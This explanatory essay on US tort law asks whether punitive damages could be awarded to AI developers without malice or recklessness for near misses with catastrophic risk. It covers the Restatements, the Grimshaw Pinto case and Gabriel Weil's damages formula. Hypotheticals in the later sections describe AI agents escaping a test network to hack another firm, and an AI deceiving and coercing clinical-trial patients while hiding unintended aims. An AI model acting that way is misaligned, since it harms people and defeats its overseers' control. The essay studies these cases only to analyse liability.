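# Punitive Damages Without Malice or Recklessness for Catastrophic-Risk Harms: What State Courts and Legislatures Could Do

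## What are punitive damages, and what do malice and recklessness mean?

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay, on top of compensation for the plaintiff's loss, to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. They are part of tort law. A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to a person or property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left, after which the patient may sue for malpractice. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, defined torts more loosely in a podcast interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, as nearly any civil wrong for which one can sue a private party, apart from breach of contract. This includes car accidents, punches and injuries from defective products.

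The usual remedy for a tort is compensatory damages, money to cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. A jury that finds the defendant liable must award compensatory damages, but it may always decline to award punitive damages. Justice Brennan, writing for the US Supreme Court in *Smith v. Wade* (1983), said that a key feature of punitive damages is that the plaintiff has no right to them, however bad the defendant's conduct.

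Courts allow punitive damages partly because compensation alone may not change behaviour. In *Guieb v. Guieb*, a Supreme Court of Hawaii decision, Justice Eddins (2025) quoted a common explanation that the prospect of punitive damages keeps businesses from treating compensatory damages as a cost of doing business.

### Common law, statutes and Restatements

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and most of it is common law, meaning rules that judges have built up case by case. A state's highest court can revise those rules when a suitable case reaches it, and a legislature can replace them by passing a statute. California's legislature, for example, wrote the grounds for punitive damages into its Civil Code ("oppression, fraud, or malice") and defined each word. Hawaii has no such statute, so in *Guieb* the judges could abandon a standard whose wording their predecessors had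 adopted in 1911.

Judges often turn to a Restatement to learn what the common law is or where it is heading. A Restatement is a set of numbered rules with commentary on one field of law, published by the American Law Institute, an independent body of judges, lawyers and academics. According to the Jenkins Law Library's *About the Restatements Series & Drafting*, an expert called a Reporter writes the draft, and the Reporter's advisers, the Institute's Council and finally its whole membership review it. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, but Restatements have a large influence. Stier and Robinette (2024) report about 90,000 citations to the torts Restatements since 1934. Eddins said that his own court respects Restatements but does not follow them "unblinkingly."

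The standard text on punitive damages is section 908 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1979. It allows a court to award them when the defendant behaved outrageously, either from an "evil motive" or with reckless indifference to other people's rights. The American Law Institute's commentary requires an element of outrage similar to that usually found in crime, and it rules out punishment for inadvertence, mistakes and errors of judgment. Justice Brennan found in 1983 that most state courts had adopted more or less the same rule, though their wording varied.

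The Institute's members have now approved a successor. According to the announcement of that vote, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), drafting of the new volume on remedies finished in May 2026, and the Third Restatement will eventually supersede all of the Second. Hawaii's court had already adopted the draft section on punitive damages, section 39. Under that section, the defendant must have intended harm, "recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of harm", or "otherwise acted in an outrageous or malicious manner". The last phrase is a deliberate catch-all. The commentary that Eddins quoted would let a jury punish sufficiently outrageous conduct even if the plaintiff never proved what the defendant was thinking. In the ordinary case, though, recklessness remains the culpability threshold, the least blameworthy state of mind or conduct for which a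 court may award punitive damages.

### One accident, five degrees of fault

Suppose a contractor is blasting rock beside a road, and a flying stone breaks a cyclist's arm. The contractor behaves differently in each version of the story below, but the cyclist's injury and medical bills stay the same.

In the mildest version, the blaster did everything right. He measured the charge correctly, covered the rock with heavy mats and posted lookouts, but a crack that nobody could have seen let one stone escape. He must still pay the cyclist compensatory damages because blasting is one of the activities subject to strict liability, which means the defendant is liable for the harm he causes even if he took reasonable care. Under Section 908, however, a jury has no ground to punish him with punitive damages.

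Now suppose he misread a chart and used slightly too much explosive. A reasonably careful blaster would have checked the figure, so this is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is the basis of most accident claims, but the commentary to section 908 excludes this kind of mistake from punishment.

Gross negligence is an extreme failure of care. The contractor uses no mats and posts no lookout because an old plan shows the road as closed, and he never checks whether it has reopened. He does not know that anyone is in danger, but his ignorance is inexcusable. State courts disagree about how to treat him. The Institute, in a passage that Eddins quoted, reads the term literally as negligence that is "especially bad", which is less than recklessness. Some courts treat the two terms as synonyms. The LSU Law Center's *Punitive Damages* treats grossly negligent conduct as bad enough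 for a punitive award, and Brennan counted gross negligence as the lowest standard that some state courts accept.

The contractor is reckless if he goes ahead despite a known or obvious serious risk that he could easily have reduced. Suppose two earlier blasts that morning threw stones onto the road, and he saw both the stones and the traffic. The mats are in his truck and would take ten minutes to lay, but he wants to finish before lunch and fires a third charge without them. Under the Third Restatement's definition, which Hawaii adopted along with section 39, the plaintiff must prove two things. The defendant must have known of the risk, or known facts that would make it obvious to another person in his situation. The burden of the precaution must also be so slight, relative to the magnitude of the risk, that failing to take it demonstrates indifference. A ten-minute precaution easily meets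 that test here. Because the burden is weighed against the risk, even an expensive precaution can count as a slight burden if the danger is large enough.

Malice, in its plainest sense, is the most culpable state of mind. The contractor recognises the cyclist as a man he hates, waits until he draws level and sets off the blast, breaking his arm. Modern tort law usually uses the term intent here, and intent does not require hatred. Under the Third Restatement, a person intends a result if he acts in order to produce it or knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. A contractor who fires with a crowd standing at the foot of the rock intends their injuries in this sense, even if he wishes them no ill.

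### Why the two words cause trouble

"Malice" in a court opinion does not always mean spite, and its meaning was central to *Smith v. Wade*. William Smith, a guard at a Missouri reformatory, put a third inmate into Daniel Wade's cell, and Wade's cellmates beat and sexually assaulted him. Smith had not looked for another cell, though one in the same dormitory had only one occupant, and another inmate had been beaten to death in that dormitory a few weeks earlier. Nobody suggested that Smith wanted Wade hurt. Smith argued that a jury should therefore not be allowed to award punitive damages against him, because the proper test was "ill will, spite, or intent to injure".

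The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The suit arose under a federal civil rights statute, but Brennan looked to state common law and found that most courts had never required actual ill will. He wrote that nineteenth-century judges used "malice" as a "hopelessly versatile and ambiguous term". Sometimes they meant real hatred, and sometimes a legal fiction that they presumed whenever a voluntary act caused a tort. In punitive damages cases, they more commonly meant gross and reckless indifference to another person's rights. The terms in "malice or recklessness" therefore overlap, because in many older cases "malice" includes recklessness.

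Hawaii's experience suggests that the traditional terms do little to help a jury. The state's model instructions defined a "wanton" act as reckless, heedless, extremely foolhardy or callous, and a "willful" act as anything from premeditated to merely indifferent to its natural consequences. Eddins thought such definitions were likely to "vex jurors", and his court replaced them with the Third Restatement's definitions of intent and recklessness.

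Recklessness is also ambiguous. Under section 500 of the Second Restatement, two kinds of people might qualify as reckless. The first realises that he is creating a high degree of risk and carries on. The second knows the same facts but doesn't appreciate the danger, although a reasonable person in his position would. Bexis, a defence-side lawyer who blogs about drug and medical device litigation, cites a 1991 Pennsylvania decision, *SHV Coal v. Continental Grain*, in which the court considered the first kind more culpable. Bexis also notes that Maine's courts define recklessness more narrowly than section 908 does. In a state that requires actual awareness of the risk, a contractor who watched the stones land but never thought about what they meant might avoid punitive damages. Under the Third Restatement's definition, he would be reckless if those facts made the danger obvious.

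### Proof, judge and jury

A plaintiff in an ordinary tort case must show that her account is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. To win punitive damages, she must usually prove the defendant's state of mind or aggravated conduct by "clear and convincing" evidence, which judges commonly explain as highly probable. This standard is higher than preponderance but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Hawaii's Supreme Court adopted it in 1989, in *Masaki v. General Motors*, reasoning that punitive damages are a form of punishment and can stigmatise a defendant much as a conviction does. The court did not change the standard for compensatory damages. A plaintiff can therefore prove her injury and the defendant's fault, collect compensation, and still lose the punitive claim because she has shown that recklessness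 was probable but not highly probable.

The judge decides questions of law, including how culpable a defendant must be for punitive damages and whether there is enough evidence for the jury to consider them. The jury decides whether the defendant's conduct met that standard, whether it deserves punishment, and how much the defendant should pay.

In *Guieb*, the first of these decisions went wrong. Two brothers, Roland and Robert Guieb, ran a chain of muffler repair shops. Roland accused Robert of taking the most profitable shop for a company that Robert alone owned. The trial judge ruled before closing arguments that the jury could not consider punitive damages. The jury then found Robert liable for fraudulent non-disclosure and awarded Roland $42,000 in compensation. The Hawaii Supreme Court held that the judge had been too strict. A trial judge in Hawaii asks only whether any evidence could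 support a punitive award, and the jury decides whether that evidence is clear and convincing.

Under section 908 of the Restatement, a jury deciding the amount of punitive damages can consider the character of the defendant's act, the nature and extent of the harm that he caused or intended to cause, and his wealth. Judge Olszewski, who set out this list in his dissent in *Kirkbride v. Lisbon Contractors, Inc*, thought it was control enough, but his colleagues held that a punitive award must also bear a reasonable relationship to the compensatory one. In *Smith v. Wade*, where the jury awarded $5,000 in punitive damages, Brennan described its decision to award them as a "discretionary moral judgment". A judge can still overturn an amount that no reasonable jury could have reached, and the US Constitution sets outer limits.

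### Abnormally dangerous activities

A defendant who took every reasonable precaution usually owes no compensation, but the blasting contractor did because of a doctrine about abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes these as uncommon activities that can create large risks for other people even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The judge decides whether an activity belongs in this category, because that is a question of law. The liability covers foreseeable harm that results from what makes the activity dangerous. If the contractor's parked truck rolled into the cyclist, she would have to prove negligence.

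Strict liability fills a gap that negligence leaves. Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to consider those questions, because whoever chooses an activity must pay for the harm it causes even after taking all due care. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI systems.

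A defendant who is strictly liable for compensation is not automatically liable for punitive damages. Strict liability lets the plaintiff win without proving that the defendant behaved badly, but punitive damages exist to punish bad behaviour. According to a background paper for the Nevada Legislature, committing a tort is not enough to justify punitive damages, and a court deciding whether to allow them looks at the character of the defendant's conduct rather than the extent of the plaintiff's harm.

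Courts can also award punitive damages in strict liability cases. In *Masaki*, a suit over a defective product, the Hawaii court allowed them if the plaintiff also proved aggravated conduct. It relied on *Wangen v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1980 Wisconsin decision that reached the same conclusion. Under strict liability, the cyclist could recover compensation without proving anything about the state of mind of the contractor who left his mats in the truck. To get punitive damages, she would also have to prove that he was reckless.

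The common law also does not always require more fault for punitive damages than for compensation. Brennan rejected the argument that it must in *Smith v. Wade*, where recklessness was the test for both. The obstacle for a plaintiff with a pure strict liability claim is the minimum level of fault that section 908 requires. Weil accepts that this is current law, writing in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that punitive damages are unavailable for ordinary negligence, "let alone strict liability".

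Weil would allow punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness after a near miss. A near miss is an event whose actual harm a court can compensate but which could have been catastrophic. His concern is activities that carry an uninsurable risk, a risk of harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it, or that no court would be left to order payment. Compensatory damages cannot deter anyone from running such a risk, because nobody will ever collect them.

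Under section 908, a defendant who took reasonable care but caused harm anyway does not owe punitive damages, whether the worst possible outcome was a broken arm or a million deaths. Could a state court or legislature change that for catastrophic risks, and should it?

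## Could the recklessness standard already reach catastrophic-risk conduct?

If a jury can already find a developer reckless for running a small risk of catastrophe, states have less reason to change their law. The Third Restatement's definition could support that finding when the developer knew of the risk and skipped an easy precaution. But many states use older definitions that require harm to be likely, and neither definition easily covers a developer who takes every easy precaution and still runs a risk of catastrophe.

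### Knowledge and burden

The test Hawaii adopted, a known or obvious risk and a slight burden of precaution, comes from section 2 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp 2008) quotes the test from a 2005 draft.

Expecting its conduct to be harmless would not by itself protect an AI developer from a finding of recklessness. Under the commentary to the Second Restatement, a person is reckless even if he "hopes or even expects that his conduct will prove harmless", provided that he realises, or should realise from facts he knows, that harm is a strong probability.

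Vague awareness of danger may not be enough, though. Bexis cites a 1997 asbestos case in which New York's highest court agreed that a punitive award could not stand. The defendant knew that heavy exposure over long periods could injure people, but the evidence did not show that it knew workers like the plaintiffs were at risk while it could still have warned them. A federal appeals court applying Tennessee law took a similar view of a pharmacy chain that knew, as everyone does, that wrongly filled prescriptions can cause harm. By the same reasoning, a developer might not owe punitive damages if it knew that advanced AI could one day cause a disaster but did not know that the system it was about to release could do so.

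The burden element is more promising for plaintiffs. Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, welcomed an early draft of section 2 because it shifted attention from the absolute size of the risk to how easily the defendant could have avoided it. In their view, callousness means creating a danger one knows is unnecessary.

Drunk driving illustrates the difference. Rapp cites estimates that Americans make between 809 million and a billion trips a year within two hours of drinking, while crashes involving alcohol injure about 254,000 people. That is at most about three injuries per 10,000 trips, which is hard to call a high probability, yet courts still find drunk drivers reckless. Section 2 provides a reason, since taking a $10 cab ride is a tiny burden compared with a possible death on the road.

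Rapp takes the "magnitude" of a risk to mean the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A tiny chance of an enormous harm can therefore be a large risk. In his interview with Filan, Weil imagined a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the value Filan said US regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer who knowingly skipped a $1 million precaution that would have removed the whole risk would look reckless, because the precaution would cost a thousandth of the expected harm. But a delay that cost the developer $2 billion would not be a slight burden relative to that harm.

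Most precautions remove only part of a risk, and section 2 gives no formula for them. If the $1 million precaution cut the risk by a hundredth, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm. The developer would want the jury to compare the precaution's cost with that $10 million, while the plaintiff would point to the full $1 billion of expected harm. The developer has the better argument, because refusing a measure that barely helps is weak evidence of indifference.

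### How likely must the harm be?

Most of the case law predates section 2 and focuses on the probability of harm. The First Restatement (1934) required a "high degree of probability" of substantial harm. The Second Restatement requires a risk substantially greater than the one that makes conduct negligent. Rapp found that some courts demanded near certainty, while others accepted knowledge that one's actions "could cause" harm. Ohio's highest court once gave a circular definition of reckless conduct, based on the strong probability of harm "that recklessness entails".

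Bexis's survey of state standards, whose latest cases date from 2015, shows how much the wording matters. The table applies some of those standards, and Hawaii's, to Weil's example of a one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. The last column is an inference from the wording, since none of these courts was deciding such a case.

| State | Risk the plaintiff must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
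| New York | So great that harm was "highly probable" | No punitive damages |
| Ohio | A "great probability" of substantial harm | No punitive damages |
| North Carolina | "Reasonably likely to result in injury" | Probably no punitive damages |
| Texas (1994 decision) | An "extreme degree of risk", considering probability and magnitude | Arguable |
| Hawaii | Large enough to make the burden of a precaution slight | Possible if the developer skipped a cheap precaution |

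Judges who have put numbers on these words have sometimes set a high minimum. A federal appeals court applying Alabama law overturned a punitive award against a breast implant maker because the rupture rate, slightly under 1 percent, was too low. The same court rejected punitive damages against a tyre company where a dangerous mismatch of parts occurred roughly once in millions of units. In a case about hormone drugs, a federal judge in Alabama thought a 0.42 percent increase in breast cancer incidence was too small to justify punitive damages. Another federal appeals court, applying Arkansas law, had let a jury consider punitive damages on the same evidence, although it threw out the award for other reasons.

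Bexis collected these rulings to help defendants, and concedes that few drug and device cases explicitly reject punitive damages on statistical grounds. The rulings also concern harms to one person at a time, so a judge who found a 1 percent chance of a ruptured implant too low to justify punitive damages has not decided how to treat a 1 percent chance of a million deaths.

A more serious obstacle is that some courts consider only the risk to the plaintiff. The court in the implant case looked at the likelihood of the injury the plaintiff suffered, and Bexis reads the New York asbestos decision the same way. After a near miss, the plaintiff has suffered a modest harm, and the catastrophe would have fallen mostly on other people, so under this approach the jury might never weigh the catastrophic risk. The plaintiff could still recover punitive damages if her own injury was likely and the developer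 ignored that danger.

Rapp suspects that judges often decide these cases by moral intuition and then assess the probabilities to fit the result. In one of his golf examples, a New Jersey court held that a golfer could be reckless after he saw another player in the "line of fire", waved at him to move, and then hit the ball anyway. In another, an Indiana court found no recklessness when a ball flew 220 yards into a neighbouring fairway and hit someone. A single shot is unlikely to hit anyone in either case, but the New Jersey golfer had seen the man. A court appalled by a developer's behaviour might likewise overlook a low probability of harm. This flexibility helps individual plaintiffs more than it helps deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to release a system cannot predict which intuition a court will follow.

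Section 2 could make the law more consistent, but Rapp doubted that courts would adopt it widely. He thought a person who creates a small risk and skips a very cheap precaution behaves inefficiently, but without the immorality people associate with recklessness. Henderson and Twerski had a similar worry and suggested requiring the magnitude of the risk to be "significant". Weil's example, with 100 expected deaths, would easily pass that test, but it would fail if a court required the probability itself to be significant.

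### The Ford Pinto

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows what a jury can do when a company knows of a danger and declines to pay for a cheap fix. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car going about 50 miles per hour braked but hit the Pinto from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

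When Ford crash-tested the design at 21 miles per hour, the impact drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. The plaintiffs presented evidence that changes costing $15.30 per car, including a stronger rear structure and a better bumper, would have kept the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Ford wanted to sell the car for no more than $2,000. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that senior management knew of the danger and the remedies and went ahead to save money.

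The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge denied Ford a new trial on the condition that the punitive award be reduced to $3.5 million, about 1.4 times the compensatory award. The appeal court upheld the reduced award. It had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, and on that view Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". California's statute required malice, but the court interpreted malice to include conscious disregard of the probability of injury, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Ford intended to injure its customers.

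The word "probability" limits the case as a precedent for catastrophic risk. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether Ford disregarded the "possible results" of its conduct. Ford objected that almost any design has some possible danger that a safer alternative would avoid. The appeals court agreed that "probability" was more accurate but found the error harmless because the plaintiffs had argued that injury was virtually certain.

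That argument works well for a product sold in large numbers. Any one Pinto would probably never catch fire, but some of the Pintos on the road were bound to be hit from behind. But a single decision to train or release an AI system may carry a one in 10,000 chance of disaster without being part of a larger group of decisions that makes disaster probable. If many developers each take such a risk many times, the combined risk rises, but a plaintiff suing one developer over one release cannot easily attribute the combined risk to that developer.

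Courts also disagree about whether a company may weigh safety against money. In a 2005 case that Bexis describes, Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected punitive damages against a lighter maker, even though children playing with butane lighters caused fires that killed about 120 people a year. The children were not using the lighters as intended, the lighters met all safety standards, and the court refused to treat the maker's attention to the cost of extra safety features as proof of wanton conduct. California courts are stricter with a company that breaks rules to save money. The notes to CACI, the state's model civil jury instructions, cite a 2016 ruling that knowingly understaffing a care facility in violation of regulations could amount to recklessness.

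### When a company answers for its employees

A company has no state of mind of its own, so a court must decide whose knowledge and indifference to attribute to it. In *Grimshaw*, the court applied section 909 of the Second Restatement, which California follows. Under that rule, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct in four situations: the employer authorised the act, the employer recklessly hired an unfit person, the employee was a manager acting within the scope of the job, or the employer or one of its managers later approved the act.

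Ford argued that two engineers who knew about the fuel tank were not managers, because they had told Copp they were powerless to change the design. The California Court of Appeal replied that a manager is someone with discretion over decisions that ultimately set company policy, whatever their title. The court did not need to decide whether the engineers were managers, because the crash results had gone up the chain of command and two vice presidents had known of the danger when the company put off the repairs.

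A punitive claim against an AI developer could therefore depend on records of who saw a test result and who approved a release. If a junior researcher noticed a dangerous behaviour and told nobody, section 909 would usually protect the company from punitive damages based on her knowledge, but not if she told the executive who then approved the release. A mid-level employee with real authority to stop a release might also count as a manager. These questions all concern what people knew, but a Rhode Island bill would create a presumption about the mental state of an AI system itself.

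### An escape during testing

Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can break into computers. It runs the test on a network that should have no outside connection. The agents find a way out and break into another firm's servers. That firm spends $2 million on repairs and sues.

In the plaintiff's best version of these facts, agents in earlier tests had probed the edge of the network, and a safety engineer had reported this to the executive in charge. Closing the last outside connection would have taken a day, but the executive wanted the results that week and told the team to continue. A jury could find the company reckless under section 2 without any evidence about catastrophe, because the executive was a manager who knew of the risk and could have reduced it with very little effort. Even in a state that requires probable harm, the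 earlier attempts would make a break-in look likely.

In the version of the facts most favorable to the company, the outcome for the servers is the same, but outside experts had checked the network, staff watched every run, and no agent had ever tried to leave before. The agents escaped through a software flaw that nobody had discovered. The company knew of no particular danger and skipped no cheap precaution, so it was not reckless, even if the escape could easily have been much worse.

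Catastrophic risk would make the difference in a case between these versions. In that case, the company knew that agents might try to escape, but a safer network would have cost $20 million and taken three months to build. That burden is heavy compared with a possible $2 million repair bill, but it might be slight compared with even a small chance that escaped agents would shut down hospitals across the country. Whether the company was reckless then depends on whether the court lets the jury count harms that could have happened to people outside the lawsuit but did not.

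The company's public statements could help the plaintiff. If its chief executive had warned that AI agents might escape control and kill people, the plaintiff would quote the warning to show that the company knew the danger and went ahead. The asbestos and pharmacy decisions suggest that a general warning would not be enough. A statement that future AI could be dangerous is weak evidence that the company knew the risk of one test on one network. An internal memo about these agents and this connection would be far stronger evidence. Courts also have a practical reason to be cautious about relying on public warnings, because companies may stop giving them if they expect them to lead to punitive damages.

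A developer that spent heavily on monitoring, outside reviews and delayed releases would argue that this spending shows it was not indifferent. That is a good argument about its general attitude, but section 2 concerns the particular precaution the developer omitted. A contractor who buys the best mats but leaves them in the truck is still reckless. Safety research can also prove that a company knew of the danger. Ford's crash tests became the core of the case against it because management saw the results and did not act on them.

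### Careful conduct that remains dangerous

Section 2 can reach a developer when the plaintiff can name an easy precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil told Filan that even the leading AI companies do not really know how to build safe systems. If he is right, a developer could adopt every known precaution and still release a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer may also decline a costly precaution without showing the indifference that section 2 requires. Finally, a developer can escape punitive damages if it knew neither of the risk nor of facts that made the risk obvious.

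A plaintiff might argue that waiting is a precaution. If a system had a one in a million chance of causing human extinction, Weil would want the company to hold it back, perhaps for six months, until researchers had better tools for understanding it. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, or $80 billion at the same value per life. Six months of lost revenue could be small beside that figure. But courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all, and a judge might be reluctant to introduce that question through the definition of recklessness. The plaintiff would also find it harder to call the burden slight if the necessary delay were longer.

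The plaintiff would also have to prove how likely these outcomes were. Weil acknowledges that specialists disagree deeply about this, and he expects opposing experts to testify. He would have the jury estimate what the developer should have believed about the risk when it released the system, using the accident as one piece of evidence. A jury can do that when it needs only a rough figure for damages. But a plaintiff would find it much harder to show by clear and convincing evidence that the risk was large enough to make a six-month delay a slight burden by comparison, when one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at zero.

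Hawaii also has a catch-all for "outrageous" conduct, so a plaintiff there could argue that risking human extinction for profit is outrageous however careful the company was. A judge could reply that a developer who took every known precaution did nothing outrageous. In a state that requires malice or recklessness, the plaintiff could not make the argument at all. A developer who took every known precaution might therefore impose 8,000 expected deaths on the public and owe no punitive damages, even though a contractor who left his mats in the truck could owe them for a broken arm.

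## Why drop the requirement, and how large would the damages be?

A contractor who leaves his mats in the truck is more to blame than a developer who takes every known precaution, so a court that follows blame will punish only the contractor. A court that aimed only to deter would ask how much harm each of them risked and how much of it they could expect to pay for. Economists have worked out how large punitive damages should be on this approach when some injurers escape liability. Weil extends their method to catastrophes after which nobody could collect damages.

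### Harms that escape a lawsuit

Suppose a factory will leak a chemical that does $100,000 of damage to its neighbours' wells unless it buys a $60,000 filter. If the neighbours were certain to trace the leak and win in court, the factory would buy the filter. But if they had only a one in four chance of winning, the factory's expected bill would be $25,000, and it would save money by doing nothing.

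Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, argued that punitive damages should make up this shortfall. The total payment should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay for it:

D = H ÷ P

Total damages (D) equal the harm (H) divided by the probability of liability (P). The factory would owe $100,000 ÷ 0.25, or $400,000, of which $100,000 is compensatory and $300,000 is punitive. Because it pays only one time in four, its expected damages are now $100,000, so it buys the filter. It would still refuse a $150,000 filter, and on this theory it should, because that filter costs more than the damage it prevents. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, calls this the multiplier principle and notes that some judges have begun to recognise it as a possible reason for punitive damages.

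The formula does not depend on malice. Polinsky and Shavell wrote that reprehensible conduct is "in itself irrelevant" and that the court should focus on the injurer's chance of escape. A man who punches a stranger in front of witnesses will almost certainly have to pay, so the formula adds almost nothing to the compensation he owes. A company that carelessly lets its factory leak would owe large punitive damages if the leaks were hard to trace, even if nobody there meant any harm. Their one other reason for punitive damages was to take away the illicit satisfaction that some people get from malicious acts. They acknowledged that their approach conflicts with existing law, under which juries consider the defendant's wealth and how reprehensible the conduct was.

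Other economists still care about the defendant's state of mind. In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) argues that people sometimes lapse because they cannot monitor themselves perfectly, and that compensatory damages give them enough reason to be careful. He reserves extra damages for intentional wrongs, which the law wants to forbid rather than price. On his view, a developer would owe only compensatory damages for an honest mistake. But Cooter's model of perfect deterrence assumes that courts make no errors and that wrongdoers are solvent. He calls these conditions unrealistic, and no developer would be solvent after its system had killed a million people.

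### Charging a near miss for the catastrophe

The multiplier principle does not work for an uninsurable risk, because nobody could pay or collect the larger award. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil adds that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing more.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) therefore proposes collecting damages earlier, which Weil describes as pulling the expected liability forward. When a near miss occurs, the developer would pay for both the injury and the uninsurable risk it had taken.

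His example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into joining rather than report the problem to the people in charge. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but the system has turned out to have aims its makers did not intend. A more capable or more patient system with the same defect might have hidden it until it could do far more damage. The makers could not have been confident beforehand that the defect would come to light with so little harm.

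Punitive damages have to apply to careful developers as well as reckless ones. Suppose juries found recklessness in only one near miss out of five. A court could multiply the award in that case by five, but the other four developers would still pay nothing for the uninsurable risk they had run, and they would have no financial reason to delay a release or build fewer systems. Weil therefore wants punitive damages to be available without malice or recklessness, alongside strict liability for compensation.

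He sets out the calculation in a forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). A plaintiff's punitive award, S, would be:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, the probability of each catastrophe multiplied by its cost.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant could have expected to cause. CP ÷ CT sets the plaintiff's share of the bill.
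- EP is an elasticity, a measure of how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. If measures that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms the system might cause.

The last fraction increases awards to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely connected to the catastrophic risk. Measures that would have stopped the clinical trial system from deceiving people might also make it less likely to deceive its makers about something worse. By contrast, if a hospital robot dropped a tray on someone's foot because its gripper was weak, a better gripper would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

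To estimate N, Weil suggests that experts identify the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and run two sets of tests for each. One set estimates the chance that the system is capable of causing it, and the other estimates the chance that it would do so if it could. If each chance were 1 in 100, the combined probability would be 1 in 10,000. The sum of the expected harms from these scenarios is a lower bound for N, because the experts may have overlooked others. Weil names METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, as possible evaluators.

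The jury would use these tests to decide what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system. The near miss could help experts choose which scenarios to study, but it should not raise their estimates, since the developer did not yet know it would happen. Weil took a looser view in his interview with Filan, treating the accident as one piece of evidence about what the developer should have believed.

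### A worked illustration

The figures here are invented. Suppose a developer releases the system described earlier, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, so N is $1 billion. The system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss like the clinical trial, with $50 million in injuries. For simplicity, assume that this is the only compensable accident the system could cause and that all the patients sue together. There is then only one elasticity, so EP ÷ EA equals 1.

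The near miss happens, and CP is $50 million. CT, the harm the developer could have expected beforehand, is a tenth of that, or $5 million. The award is therefore $1 billion × 10, or $10 billion, 200 times the compensatory damages. That ratio may exceed the Supreme Court's limits.

The award is so large because the developer had only a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay it. Before the release, its expected punitive damages were a tenth of $10 billion, or $1 billion, which equals the expected uninsurable harm. The reasoning is the same as in the factory case, except that here the probability is that of the near miss and the harm has not happened.

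Now suppose a delay costing $900 million would have eliminated the catastrophic risk. A jury applying the Third Restatement would probably not consider that burden slight relative to a $1 billion risk, so the developer could refuse to wait without being reckless. Under Weil's formula, the developer would save money by waiting. Dropping the recklessness requirement therefore matters most for precautions that are expensive but still worth taking.

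The size of the injury does not affect the punitive award in this illustration. If the trial had injured one patient at a cost of $500,000, CT would have been $50,000 and the punitive award would still have been $10 billion, or 20,000 times the compensatory damages. High ratios are normal under this formula because it bases the punitive award on the risk to the public, while compensatory damages cover only the plaintiff's injury.

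Weil's post leaves some doubt about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but a few paragraphs later he says that finding it means estimating how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On the second reading, CT would be $50 million and the award only $1 billion. The developer would have expected to pay $100 million for a $1 billion risk. The two readings give similar results for a system with millions of users, some of whom will almost certainly be injured. For a rare near miss, only the first reading makes the developer bear the full cost of the risk.

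A more serious difficulty arises if the jury also considers human extinction. As before, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction carries an expected harm of $80 billion, which is eighty times the expected harm in the original illustration even though the event is a hundred times less likely. The table adds various extinction estimates to the original $1 billion risk.

| Estimated chance of extinction | Total expected uninsurable harm | Punitive award after the near miss | Multiple of the $50 million compensatory award |
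|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $1 billion | $10 billion | 200 |
| 1 in 10 million | $9 billion | $90 billion | 1,800 |
| 1 in a million | $81 billion | $810 billion | 16,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $801 billion | $8 trillion | about 160,000 |

At a probability of one in a million, extinction accounts for almost 99 percent of the award. Human extinction has never happened, and specialists' estimates of its likelihood differ widely, yet the jury's view of it would affect the award far more than anything the jury could learn about the accident. These figures count only people now alive and would be much larger if the jury also valued future generations.

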